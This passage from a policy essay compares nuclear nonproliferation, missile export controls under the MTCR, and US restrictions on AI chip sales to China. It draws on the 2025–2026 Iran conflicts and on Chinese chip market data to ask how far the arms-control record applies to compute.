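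The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* records that fighting resumed despite the pledges. The 60 days following the signing ended on 17 August without a final agreement. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, held indirect talks with the American envoy Steve Witkoff in New York on 21 September and later said that Iran had presented a plan. President Masoud Pezeshkian told Fox News that week that Iran was willing to accept verification only as part of a wider deal. By late November the talks were deadlocked and Iran was withholding inspections to use in bargaining, which gives it a reason to keep inspectors out even of places where they would be safe.

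### Iran's debate about leaving the treaty

Iranian politicians were already talking about building a bomb before the 2025 strikes on the country's enrichment plants, though the strikes gave those who wanted one a much stronger argument. Ali Khamenei, who became Iran's supreme leader in 1989, had declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam, and Iran presented this ruling to the IAEA in 2005. But in May 2024, weeks after Israel and Iran had exchanged fire directly, his adviser Kamal Kharrazi said that Iran would have to change its military doctrine if its existence were threatened.

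The campaign to leave the NPT has moved slowly through parliament. In September 2026 legislators sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board, according to the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Nine days later the deputy speaker, Ali Nikzad, said parliament would consider the proposal (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). In November a legislator named Qashqavi called withdrawal a "serious national demand" and questioned what use the treaty was after the attacks (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)). Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) describes an intense debate that had spread from parliament to wider society.

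Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would pass a withdrawal law quickly once the country's leadership had decided, which shows that the decision rests with the leadership (Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026), from the Russian parliament's newspaper). No vote is known to have followed by early December. For months the leadership has let legislators threaten withdrawal but has not acted on the threat, which suggests that it finds the threat useful in negotiations or has not agreed on what to do.

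Iran would gain less secrecy by leaving the NPT than North Korea did in 2003, because it has already shut out most inspections while remaining a member. Leaving would end its legal obligation to let inspectors back in, but it would also weaken its complaint that two nuclear-armed countries attacked the inspected plants of a treaty member. Russia and China rely on similar legal arguments when they defend Iran at the IAEA. The treaty also requires three months' notice, which would give Israel and the United States time to strike before the withdrawal took effect.

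The treaty's review conference in New York in spring 2026 deadlocked over Iran. Members' obligations did not change, because the treaty stays in force whether or not a conference agrees. But the deadlock left them without a joint position on attacks against inspected sites or on a member that refuses inspections. Iran's legislators cite such attacks as a reason to leave the treaty.

### Weighing the damage against the lost knowledge

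Bombing clearly stopped a dangerous buildup of enriched uranium. Between February and May 2025, Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew by about 45 kilograms a month, enough for one more bomb each month. At that pace, Iran would have added about 800 kilograms by December 2026, or eighteen bombs' worth. The bombing prevented all of that only if no agreement would have halted the work and Iran has not enriched in secret, but even half that amount would matter. Neither Stuxnet nor the killings had a comparable effect.

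However, in early June 2025 governments knew how much enriched uranium Iran had and roughly where it was. Iran could have made weapons-grade uranium within days or weeks, but inspectors visited its plants often and would probably have noticed. Now a small secret plant might take a month or so to do the same, and the only warning would come from spies and satellites. There is a real chance of a warning, because Israeli intelligence has penetrated Iran deeply, judging by how many scientists it found at home on the first night of Israel's attack. A warning is most likely at sites already being watched, such as Isfahan, and least likely for uranium that may have left Fordow by truck.

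It is harder to establish whether Iran's leaders now want a bomb more than before. They have not left the treaty, and in June 2026 they repeated their promise not to build a bomb. When the second war began, the IAEA had still seen no evidence of an organised weapons programme. This apparent restraint could be due to fear of another attack, a lack of working equipment or a wish for sanctions relief. Iran could also have a weapons programme that nobody has found. No public evidence so far favours fear of attack over the other explanations, though supporters of force tend to credit it.

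Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor that Israel bombed in 2007, but Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 raid on its reactor with a larger secret programme. Syria had little industry of its own to build a replacement. Iran is closer to Iraq in its number of trained specialists and, unlike Iraq, has built thousands of centrifuges itself. Force is therefore less likely to stop Iran's programme for long, unless the threat of more bombing persuades Iran not to use what it knows.

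An inventory of Iran's most highly enriched uranium would help show whether the strikes worked. If inspectors found nearly all of the 440 kilograms in the tunnels and the rubble, the strikes would look much more successful, because Iran would have left the material alone for a year and a half. If 100 kilograms were missing, enough for two bombs, the attacks would have led Iran to hide material that had been under inspection. Samples from the Isfahan plant could show whether Iran had ever enriched uranium there.

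Evidence about motive will take longer to emerge. The strongest would be a record of what Iran's leaders ordered after June 2025. There were signs that February that a secret team was already looking for a quicker route to a bomb. If the leaders told the team to speed up, that would support Kimball and Bunn, but if they told it to stop for fear of another attack, that would support Albright and Bolton. Without such records, Iran's conduct in a quieter period would help. If the threat of attack recedes, inspectors return and Iran still does not rebuild, it will be showing restraint, though sanctions relief might be as much the reason as the bombing.

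## What happens with no treaty behind the controls? Missiles

Before the bombing of June 2025, inspectors estimated Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms. Nobody outside Iran had a comparable figure for its missiles, because no treaty limits them or requires inspections. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) restricts only exports. If a treaty and inspections do much to restrain countries that can make their own weapons, long-range missiles should have spread more widely than nuclear weapons.

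Powerful missiles have spread, though not everywhere. Spector (2018), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*, counted ten countries with both powerful missiles and weapons of mass destruction: the nine nuclear-armed states and Syria, which had chemical weapons. Iran, Saudi Arabia, South Korea, Taiwan, Yemen and a few owners of ageing Soviet Scuds had powerful missiles but no weapons of mass destruction. Most countries had neither.

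### From Scud copies to an export business

By most accounts, the Soviet Union would not sell Scuds to North Korea, which got a few from Egypt around 1980 instead. North Korean engineers took them apart, flew their first copies in 1984 and were producing them in quantity about three years later. Iran, then at war with Iraq and under missile attack, helped pay for the work and bought about a hundred. In 1993, North Korea flew the Nodong, an enlarged Scud, which it sold to Iran and Pakistan.

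Some missile engineers doubt that a poor country could copy a missile so quickly with so few test flights, and suspect that North Korea also had Soviet parts and specialists. If they are right, North Korea became self-reliant later than the dates suggest, but it clearly makes its own missiles now.

China was Pakistan's second supplier. American intelligence concluded that it sent Pakistan about thirty M-11 missiles in the early 1990s and helped build a missile factory near Rawalpindi. Spector seems too generous in counting China's 1992 decision not to transfer M-11s as a success for the MTCR. In 2000 the US government found that Chinese organisations had supplied Pakistan with goods from the regime's strictest category. In 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, China promised to halt missile exports. American officials told Spector that China was committed to its export rules but could not enforce them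 across so much trade.

India took its missile technology from its space programme. American, French and German organisations helped Indian rocket engineers for years before the country's first satellite launcher, the SLV-3, reached orbit in 1980. The SLV-3's project director, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, moved to military research in 1982, and the Agni missile of 1989 used the launcher's solid-fuel first stage.

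| | Main foreign sources | Later missile exports |
|---|---|---|
| India | Western help with space rockets, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile | Short-range cruise missiles, developed with Russia, to the Philippines |
| Pakistan | China, North Korea | No long-range missiles known |
| Iran | Libya, North Korea, China | Hezbollah, the Houthis in Yemen, Russia |
| North Korea | Egypt, the Soviet Union | Iran, Pakistan, Libya, Syria, Yemen, Russia |

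North Korea and Iran both went from buying missiles to selling them, and neither had any reason to follow the MTCR's rules. In November 2017 Saudi forces intercepted a missile fired from Yemen at Riyadh's airport. An American general said missiles from Yemen carried Iranian markings, while Iran said Yemen could make its own (Davenport, 2017). Iran later supplied Russia with Shahed attack drones for the war in Ukraine. By March 2026 Russia was reportedly preparing to ship an improved version back to Iran (Iran Watch, 2026).

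In December 2002 Spanish sailors boarded a freighter, the So San, and found fifteen North Korean Scuds bound for Yemen, hidden under sacks of cement. The United States let the ship continue because no international law forbade North Korea to sell the missiles or Yemen to buy them. UN resolutions did not ban North Korean missile exports until 2006.

### Argentina's Condor

The MTCR's main success was helping to stop the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing to carry about 500 kilograms up to 1,000 kilometres. Argentina's military government had started with a small research rocket in 1979, the year after it nearly went to war with Chile. A secret decree approved the larger missile in April 1985, under a civilian president. Iraq provided money, Egypt sent technicians, and a group of European firms called Consen supplied much of the expertise.

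Argentina therefore depended on companies in countries that would soon join or help to found the MTCR. NTI says that the regime's creation in 1987 and the breakdown of Iraqi funding cut the flow of expertise and cash. President Carlos Menem cancelled the Consen contract in August 1990, the month Iraq invaded Kuwait, and had formally ended the project by November. The Argentine air force fought to keep control of the project into 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Menem then gave it to a civilian space agency and closed the missile factory. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the United States had offered to sponsor Argentina for MTCR membership if it handed over all the sensitive Condor equipment. Argentina joined later that year.

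An American official told reporters in 1992 that Condor's end was "directly attributable" to the MTCR, according to Gomez, who covered the briefing for a US government news service. An Arms Control Association article calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best" and treats the embargo as one contributing factor even in the strongest cases. This sceptical account fits Argentina better, because Menem also wanted closer ties with Washington and firmer control over his armed forces, and he had lost his Iraqi backer. But the embargo did delay the missile and make it more expensive at a time when few politicians wanted to defend it.

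Spector's list of successes also includes Brazil, Taiwan and South Africa, which abandoned missiles or related space rockets in the early 1990s. Several eastern European countries destroyed their Scuds. He acknowledges that outside factors, such as a new government, the Soviet collapse or a wish to join Western institutions, helped in nearly every case. He thinks the MTCR gave diplomats an agreed standard that they could press countries to meet when these opportunities arose.

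He adds that countries giving up nuclear weapons found it easier to give up the missiles that might have carried them. The effort against nuclear weapons may therefore deserve some of the credit for the MTCR's successes. But Argentina ended the Condor about five years before it joined the NPT, so joining the treaty did not cause it to end the program. Argentina probably did both because its government's goals had changed.

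The pressure that worked on Argentina gave much less leverage over India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea. All four expected to need missiles against a particular enemy. Pakistan and Iran could turn to China and North Korea when Western firms refused them, and North Korea earned money from missiles instead of losing it. India wanted better relations with Washington, but it had trained its rocket engineers before the MTCR existed. The regime also started late, in 1987, when North Korea had already been flying Scud copies for three years.

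### Pauses and promises

Countries that can build long-range missiles have sometimes paused flight tests without a treaty. India flew the Agni three times by 1994, then stopped for five years, partly under American pressure. In September 1999 North Korea agreed to suspend long-range flight tests during talks with the United States, which eased some sanctions in return. North Korea kept to this until July 2006. It also asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting missiles, but the two sides never reached a deal. Other governments could check the pauses without inspectors because radar and satellites detect launches, but they had no way to check whether production had stopped.

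Iran's limit was harder to verify. In October 2017 its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, restricted its ballistic missiles to a range of 2,000 kilometres. *Iran’s Supreme Leader Limits Ballistic Missile Range* (2017), from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the Revolutionary Guard's commander, Mohammad Ali Jafari, as saying that American forces in the region were already within that distance and that Iran could build longer-range missiles if it wanted to. Israel was also in range, so Iran gave up little by setting the limit.

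The order may have been meant partly for Europe. Two and a half weeks earlier, Trump had complained that the JCPOA left out missiles, and Britain, France and Germany had offered to work on the issue separately. About three weeks after the order, a senior Guard commander warned that Iran would extend its missiles' range if Europe became a threat. The Iran Times (2021) noted that he did not mention Khamenei's order and suspected it was propaganda rather than policy.

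Outsiders could not settle the question by looking at the missiles. A missile flies further with a lighter warhead, so its owner can change its range by changing the warhead. According to The War Zone, experts already believed in 2017 that Iran's Khorramshahr missile could exceed the limit. There was also no sign that the order covered satellite launchers, which use some of the same technology.

Iran has dropped its self-imposed limit on missile range. The strikes that opened the 2026 war killed Khamenei, according to CFR. In March Iran fired two missiles at the American and British base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away. One failed in flight. An American warship fired an interceptor at the other, which did not reach the base. In October an army spokesman said that Iran had decided to increase the range of its missiles because of the conflict with the United States, according to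 the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Decides to Increase Range of Its Missiles* (2026). The Guard's spokesman, Hossein Mohebbi, confirmed in November that the restriction "has been lifted for us" (ABC News' *Iran says it has lifted its self-imposed limit on missile ranges* (2026)).

Whether Iran has a working missile with a longer range is less certain. ABC News reports that Iran is not known to have one, while Iran Watch concludes from the war that Iran's missiles fly further than outsiders had thought. The Diego Garcia attack suggests that Iran intended to strike at longer range, but it does not prove a range of 4,000 kilometres, since neither missile reached the island. The attack was the first public evidence that Iran had abandoned its missile limit, whereas inspectors reported each step within months when it abandoned the JCPOA's limits.

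India agreed in 2005 to follow the MTCR's export guidelines as part of its nuclear agreement with the United States, and joined the regime in June 2016. Italy had held up its application the year before, apparently because of a dispute over two Italian marines whom India had detained. Spector notes that the United States had made some earlier applicants give up their large missiles before joining. India kept its large missiles, as France, Russia, Britain and the United States had.

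MTCR membership restricts India's missile exports but not the missiles it develops for itself. India and Russia had kept the range of their BrahMos cruise missile to 290 kilometres, just under the MTCR's threshold, because Russia was a member. They extended the range after India joined. In March 2024 India tested an Agni missile carrying several warheads. India is not known to have sold long-range missiles, either before 2005 or since, so admitting it to the MTCR recognised existing restraint, much as the nuclear exemption did.

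### Pakistan's larger rocket motors

On 18 December 2024 the United States imposed sanctions on Pakistan's National Development Complex, the state body behind its long-range missiles, and on three companies in Karachi. The State Department accused them of working to obtain missile-testing equipment and vehicle chassis for launchers. The next day Jon Finer, the deputy national security adviser, said that Pakistan was developing the means to test much larger rocket motors and could eventually strike the United States. Pakistan's longest-range missile, the Shaheen-III, flies about 2,750 kilometres, enough to reach all of India.

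Pakistan called the sanctions biased and says its missiles are only meant to deter India. It had broken no treaty, so Washington could punish it only under American law. A state missile laboratory is unlikely to keep money in American banks, and the United States had already sanctioned seven Pakistani bodies in 2016 without ending the programme. The penalties matter more as a warning to foreign companies. They also suggest that Pakistan still needed some imports 26 years after its first Ghauri flight, at least for rockets bigger than those it already made. Controls may slow the development of a missile that could cross an ocean, but they no longer affect whether Pakistan can hit Delhi.

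### The United States changes its own rules

The MTCR treats large drones like missiles. From 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax the rules for slower drones. The talks failed after two years, so in July 2020 the United States acted alone and began treating drones that fly below 800 kilometres an hour as less sensitive goods, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 15 September 2025 it went further and said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover.

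An official expected the U.S. reinterpretation of MTCR rules to put American drone makers ahead of Turkish and Chinese rivals (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The policy cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones, according to Reuters (2025).

The commercial argument resembles the foreign-availability test for computers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) lists only France, Italy, Germany and Britain, all MTCR members, as buyers of large American drones. It also cites reports that China and the United Arab Emirates export drones of this class. Saudi Arabia already had armed Chinese drones, so an American refusal mainly affected the quality of its fleet and who profited from supplying it.

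Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the rules on drones could help justify relaxing them on ballistic and cruise missiles with ordinary warheads. Some Americans now want to relax the missile rules too. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that spreading American missiles to chosen partners is "part of the solution" and calls for more radical reform of the presumption against sales. Others consider the danger from drones modest, and RAND studies in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles.

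Washington could make the change without anyone's agreement because each member interprets the guidelines for itself. No party to the NPT can change its terms alone. A government can still ignore or leave a treaty, much as the United States left the JCPOA, a non-treaty agreement, but it cannot so easily change a treaty's rules and claim to be following them.

### Iran's missiles after the 2026 war

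Iran makes nearly all its own weapons. It accounted for 0.05 percent of world arms imports between 2021 and 2025, according to the German broadcaster DW. Attacks since 2024 have hit more than forty sites in its ballistic missile industry, according to *Iran Faces Severe Challenges to Rebuild Missile and Drone Production* (Lamson, 2026). Lamson, a former CIA analyst, says the targets included bottlenecks such as guidance, propulsion and final assembly.

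By November 2026 Iran was nevertheless making about 50 ballistic missiles a month and had at least 1,700 left, according to a Western intelligence assessment cited in Cregor (2026), *Iran ‘building 50 missiles a month’ in push to replenish arsenal*. American intelligence put the number left at 1,500 to 2,500, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

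These figures are hard to reconcile with other public estimates, which Lamson calls "all over the map". Israel estimated that Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles before the war, and Bloomberg Economics counts at least 2,200 launches since, which leaves at most 300. Seven months of production at 50 a month would add 350, for a total of at most 650, before subtracting the missiles destroyed by bombs. In late March American intelligence was confident that bombs had destroyed about a third of the arsenal. Either Iran started with many more missiles than Israel thought, or some of the later figures are badly wrong. Israel may also have left out shorter-range missiles, which can reach the Gulf states but not Israel.

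The production figure also depends on the baseline. The Western assessment puts production at about half of prewar capacity, which implies 100 a month before February 2026. But Arms Control Wonk's *Always Be Casting* estimated that Iran could have made up to 217 a month at full capacity, before the damage of June 2025. Iran has recovered less than a quarter of that.

Lamson thinks Iran is probably assembling missiles from finished parts stored before the war. It could make hundreds or even thousands this way, then slow down sharply when the parts run out. Making new solid-fuel motors takes large industrial mixers. A researcher who spoke to AP after the 2025 war inferred from Israel's choice of targets that mixing was the bottleneck. If the bombing has left Iran needing to import new mixers, refusing to supply them will be useful again, at least for a time. Much would then depend on China,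 whose companies have sold Iran propellant ingredients and whose government does not recognise the restored UN sanctions.

### What the treaty and inspectors added

The NPT gave governments a legal reason to act against Iran's nuclear program, but no similar treaty covered its missiles. Iran's president could say in 2017 that making missiles broke no international law, and the UN resolution then in force only "called on" Iran not to test missiles designed to carry nuclear weapons. By contrast, the IAEA could find that Iran had broken a nuclear agreement, and in 2006 the Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium. Iran kept enriching for years, but the order gave many countries a shared basis for the sanctions that helped produce the JCPOA.

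Inspections added to what was known about nuclear programmes, and missiles could have been inspected too. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council limited Iraq to missiles with a range of 150 kilometres and sent inspectors to check. They accounted for 817 of the 819 Scuds that Iraq had bought from the Soviet Union. In 2003 their successors found that a new Iraqi missile had flown about 30 kilometres over the limit, and began destroying the stock. By contrast, estimates of Iran's arsenal today differ by a thousand missiles. Iraq's case shows that inspectors can count missiles, but Iraq accepted inspections only after losing a war, so it is not evidence that a country would agree to them voluntarily.

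The treaty's effect on what governments want is much harder to isolate, because nuclear weapons also carry a stigma that missiles lack. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but a government that gives up missiles loses a weapon it expects to use. In 2026, Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones and made its opponents use up at least 1,000 Patriot interceptors, about a year and a half of production at current rates.

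In 2001 South Korea agreed with the United States to limit its missiles to a range of 300 kilometres. The two governments raised the limit to 800 kilometres in 2012 and dropped it in 2021, while South Korea remained a non-nuclear member of the NPT under full inspection. If the treaty matters, we would expect the nuclear limit to outlast the missile limit within the same country, as it did. But the United States also wanted its ally to have longer-range missiles and did not want it to have the bomb, so American preferences could explain the same result.

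## How far does the record apply to AI chips?

Export controls on AI chips, like those on missiles, have no treaty behind them. These chips supply the vast calculating power, which developers call "compute", needed to train AI models and run them for users. The United States has restricted sales of the best chips to China since 2022. Chinese firms now make AI chips in large numbers, as Iran could make its own centrifuges by 2015. But a country competing with American AI companies would gain little from 5,000 outdated chips, while the same number of outdated centrifuges can enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year.

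### Uranium or the Soviet embargo?

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) is the proposal that borrows most directly from the nuclear regime. An international agency modelled on the IAEA would check that governments properly regulate the training of the largest AI models, and only states that passed could import advanced chips. Belfield calls this a Non-Proliferation Treaty for AI, but it works more like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 rule, which made sales depend on inspections. That rule came too late to stop India and Pakistan, and a ban on importing chips would be similarly weak against a country that makes its own.

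Belfield argues that chips are nevertheless easier to control than nuclear goods. Each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have only one to three. Training the largest models is also hard to hide. Belfield estimates that by 2030 a single training run could use tens of millions of chips like Nvidia's H100 and 5 gigawatts of electricity, whereas one diesel generator could power Kemp's centrifuge plant. Both points are fair, but the number of companies that make the best chips does not show how many could make worse ones. The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve mainly through more compute. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken it.

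Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare AI chips to uranium, because states that secured uranium could limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They want governments to know where high-end chips are and to keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain a superpower, expecting its rivals to hack its training runs or even attack its data centres if it tried to dominate others through AI. They call this threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Their nonproliferation policy is thus meant for countries that cannot make advanced chips, while they rely on deterrence for China.

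For China, Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, look to a different precedent. The United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, from 1949 to 1994 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. A related body applied controls to China. CoCom was as informal as the nuclear and missile supplier groups, but its main target was a superpower that already had the bomb. Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from it:

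- Controls that start small grow over time, which makes them harder to enforce and encourages suppliers to break ranks.
- The target gets much of the technology anyway, and China makes better use of it than the Soviet Union did.
- Controls cause quarrels among allies, and China divides America's allies more than the Soviet Union did, because they feel less threatened by it and trade with it more.

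The lesson that export controls tend to grow fits the chip controls fairly well. American officials pushed for wider CoCom lists after the Korean War broke out and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In the 1970s they shifted their attention from finished products to the know-how for making them. The controls on China began with individual companies such as Huawei, spread to the whole chip industry in 2022, and now cover the repair of chipmaking machines. But Washington has also loosened some of them.

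The best-known breach of CoCom's export controls is a better warning about chipmaking machines than about chips. Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines, which American investigators linked in 1987 to much quieter submarine propellers. A smuggled AI chip adds only its own compute, but a smuggled chipmaking machine could help produce thousands of chips, just as one milling machine can shape many propellers.

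How long CoCom delayed the Soviet Union is hard to estimate. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But he was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon reported that the Soviet Union was catching up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mostly because its economy could not absorb the technology it did get. If they are right, the same controls would hold China back less, since Chinese firms absorb foreign technology well and improve on it.

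### What China makes

Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, had about 95 percent of China's AI chip sales before the controls, according to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The independent research firm IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 percent and Huawei's at 28 percent in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

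According to IDC figures in 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips to China in those six months, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, and held 34 percent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from between 300,000 and 400,000. Four other Chinese companies supplied another 19 percent of the market. The whole market therefore came to about two million chips, of which the five Chinese companies supplied roughly 940,000.

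TrendForce, a research firm in Taipei, expects an even larger Chinese share. Its forecast for 2026, reported in Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026), gives Chinese chip suppliers 56 percent of the AI server market, chips designed by Chinese internet companies 23 percent, and foreign suppliers 21 percent. In IDC's count, the Chinese share would be only 66 percent even if every company it left unnamed were Chinese. The two firms may be measuring different things, or TrendForce may expect foreign sales to fall sharply in the second half of the year. Huawei claims that its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's figures contradict this for the first half of the year, though it may have become true since.

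IDC's figures count chips, not compute. If, hypothetically, the average Chinese chip did half the work of the average Nvidia chip sold in China, the five Chinese companies would have supplied less compute with 47 percent of the chips than Nvidia did with 34 percent. IDC does not say which Nvidia models it counted, so nobody can calculate the actual shares of compute from its figures.

Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times (2026) in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek train their models largely on Nvidia chips and run them more on Chinese ones. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. In July, Li drew the same distinction between training and running models in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules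 frontier training* (2026). An American refusal to sell chips no longer decides whether China can run AI models at scale, but it still affects how well Chinese companies can train new ones.

Huawei also cannot make enough chips. It recently raised the price of one model by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce. Memory is probably one of the scarcest. An AI chip needs very fast memory beside it, or it spends much of its time waiting for data. American controls have cut Chinese chipmakers off from the latest memory made by the three main foreign suppliers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei says its newest chips use memory of its own design, but it has said little about how much of that memory anyone can produce.

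Similar caution applies to Chinese claims about chipmaking machines. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who says the gap with the world's best is "no longer wide". It also reports a claim by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment that its lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, have helped produce more than 10 million wafers. But these are "dry" machines, an older type that prints coarser patterns than the best foreign ones. They could let China make ordinary chips without imported equipment well before they helped it match Nvidia.

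SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, expects a severe industry-wide shortage of manufacturing capacity in 2027, so Huawei would have some supply problems even without American controls.

### What Washington still refuses to sell

The American rules changed direction twice in 2026. In January the Commerce Department dropped its presumption against sales of Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip to China. It now decides case by case, subject to a 25 percent tariff and a cap on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The rule in the Federal Register requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States. Exporters must also list any remote users of the chips who are in China or belong to a Chinese company. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, remain off the market in China.

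By the time Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia's falling share there is therefore partly the result of Chinese policy.

In November the US government tightened its rules on chips outside China, where Chinese companies had been getting compute by renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's foreign branches already required a licence, as the Commerce Department's export control bureau had reminded exporters in its guidance (BIS, 2026). The new rule extends to data centres that other companies own. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a higher risk of diversion. It took effect on 19 November,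 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

Congress may go further. Its leaders plan to add three bills to the annual defence act, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least eighteen months. The other two would make companies track the location of advanced chips and press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines, according to the Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Congress had passed none of them by early December. One campaigner for stricter AI rules put the odds of at least a couple of such measures passing at up to 65 percent, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

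### Where chips and centrifuges part

A centrifuge from 1960 can still enrich uranium for a bomb, which is why Kemp thinks export controls no longer work. An old chip also does everything it did when new, but a competitor with newer chips can do far more for the same money and electricity. Denying access to the best chips can therefore keep working for as long as they keep improving, as it did for a while with supercomputers.

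Software complicates this because developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute, so an old chip can do more useful work today than when it was new. Someone who needs only a fixed level of ability, such as a model good enough to help with a cyberattack, may eventually get it from chips that no longer appear on any control list. Once a developer publishes a capable model, anyone with enough chips to run it can use it without training their own. Refusing to sell chips cannot undo the publication, just as nobody could withdraw Zippe's centrifuge reports.

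Quantity also matters more for AI than for nuclear weapons. Five bombs can deter an invasion, and a small secret plant can make them. A country that wants to compete in AI needs hundreds of thousands of chips, and more every year. This should make smuggling less dangerous than it was for centrifuges. The Straits Times describes the flow of Nvidia's best chips into China as modest. But commercial channels can carry much more. Nvidia reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Megaspeed, a partner that American officials suspect of helping China get restricted chips. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, that would buy 300,000 chips, nearly half of what Nvidia shipped to China in the first half of 2026. Some of the chips may have gone to China, but nobody has shown how many.

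Chips have a vast civilian market, which Pakistan's centrifuges never had. Morgan Stanley expects the Chinese market for AI computing to reach 646 billion yuan (more than $90 billion) a year by 2030. Each sale that Washington blocks leaves a customer for a Chinese company, which can spend the revenue on a better chip. Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt. The civilian market also makes a buyer's purpose harder to judge. Uranium enriched to 60 percent was a warning in itself, but the same AI chip can translate documents or help design a weapon.

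Unlike India, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea, China is a recognised nuclear power and can veto any UN sanctions. It is also less vulnerable to the American penalties that Miller studied, because it relies on the United States only for some trade and can retaliate against American companies.

No treaty or settled norm forbids countries from having AI compute. The NPT gave other governments a legal reason to act against Iran. A Chinese company that buys a restricted chip may break American law, but China breaks no promise by having the chip. Washington must therefore persuade each ally separately to give up sales.

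### How many chips a lag costs

A country that makes its own chips but lags behind the leader needs more chips to do the same work. If the performance of the leader's chips doubles every D years and the country's chips are L years behind, each of its chips does 2^(−L/D) as much work as one of the leader's. If the lag is four years and performance doubles every two, the fraction is 2^(−2), or a quarter, so the country needs four chips to match each of the leader's.

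The table shows how many chips the second producer needs to match one of the leader's. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of China's lag.

| Lag | Performance doubles every year | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Four years | 16 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Six years | 64 | 8 | 4 |

With a fourfold disadvantage per chip, a country would need two million chips to match a leader with 500,000. China's five largest chip makers could ship that many in a little over a year at their early 2026 rate. But if the leader bought 500,000 newer chips in the meantime, China would need more than two million extra to keep up.

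Iran was in a similar position with its weak centrifuges, but a bomb takes a fixed amount of enrichment work, so enough weak machines would eventually complete it. Whether the same is true of AI chips depends on the goal of denial. If the danger begins at a fixed amount of compute, a country four years behind reaches that amount about four years late, and denial has delayed it by at most that long. If the goal is to have more compute than a rival, the lag matters for as long as it lasts.

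The lag can change. Huawei plans a new generation of chips in each of the next two years and promises that each will be twice as powerful as the last. If the power of Nvidia's chips also doubled every year, Huawei would stay as far behind as it is now. If Nvidia took two years to double it, Huawei would cut a fourfold gap to a twofold one by 2028. This is Huawei's own forecast, and the company would also have to make the new chips in large numbers.

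The calculation leaves out at least three practical problems:

- **Power.** If an old chip uses as much electricity as a new one, four times as many chips need four times the electricity, and more buildings and cooling.
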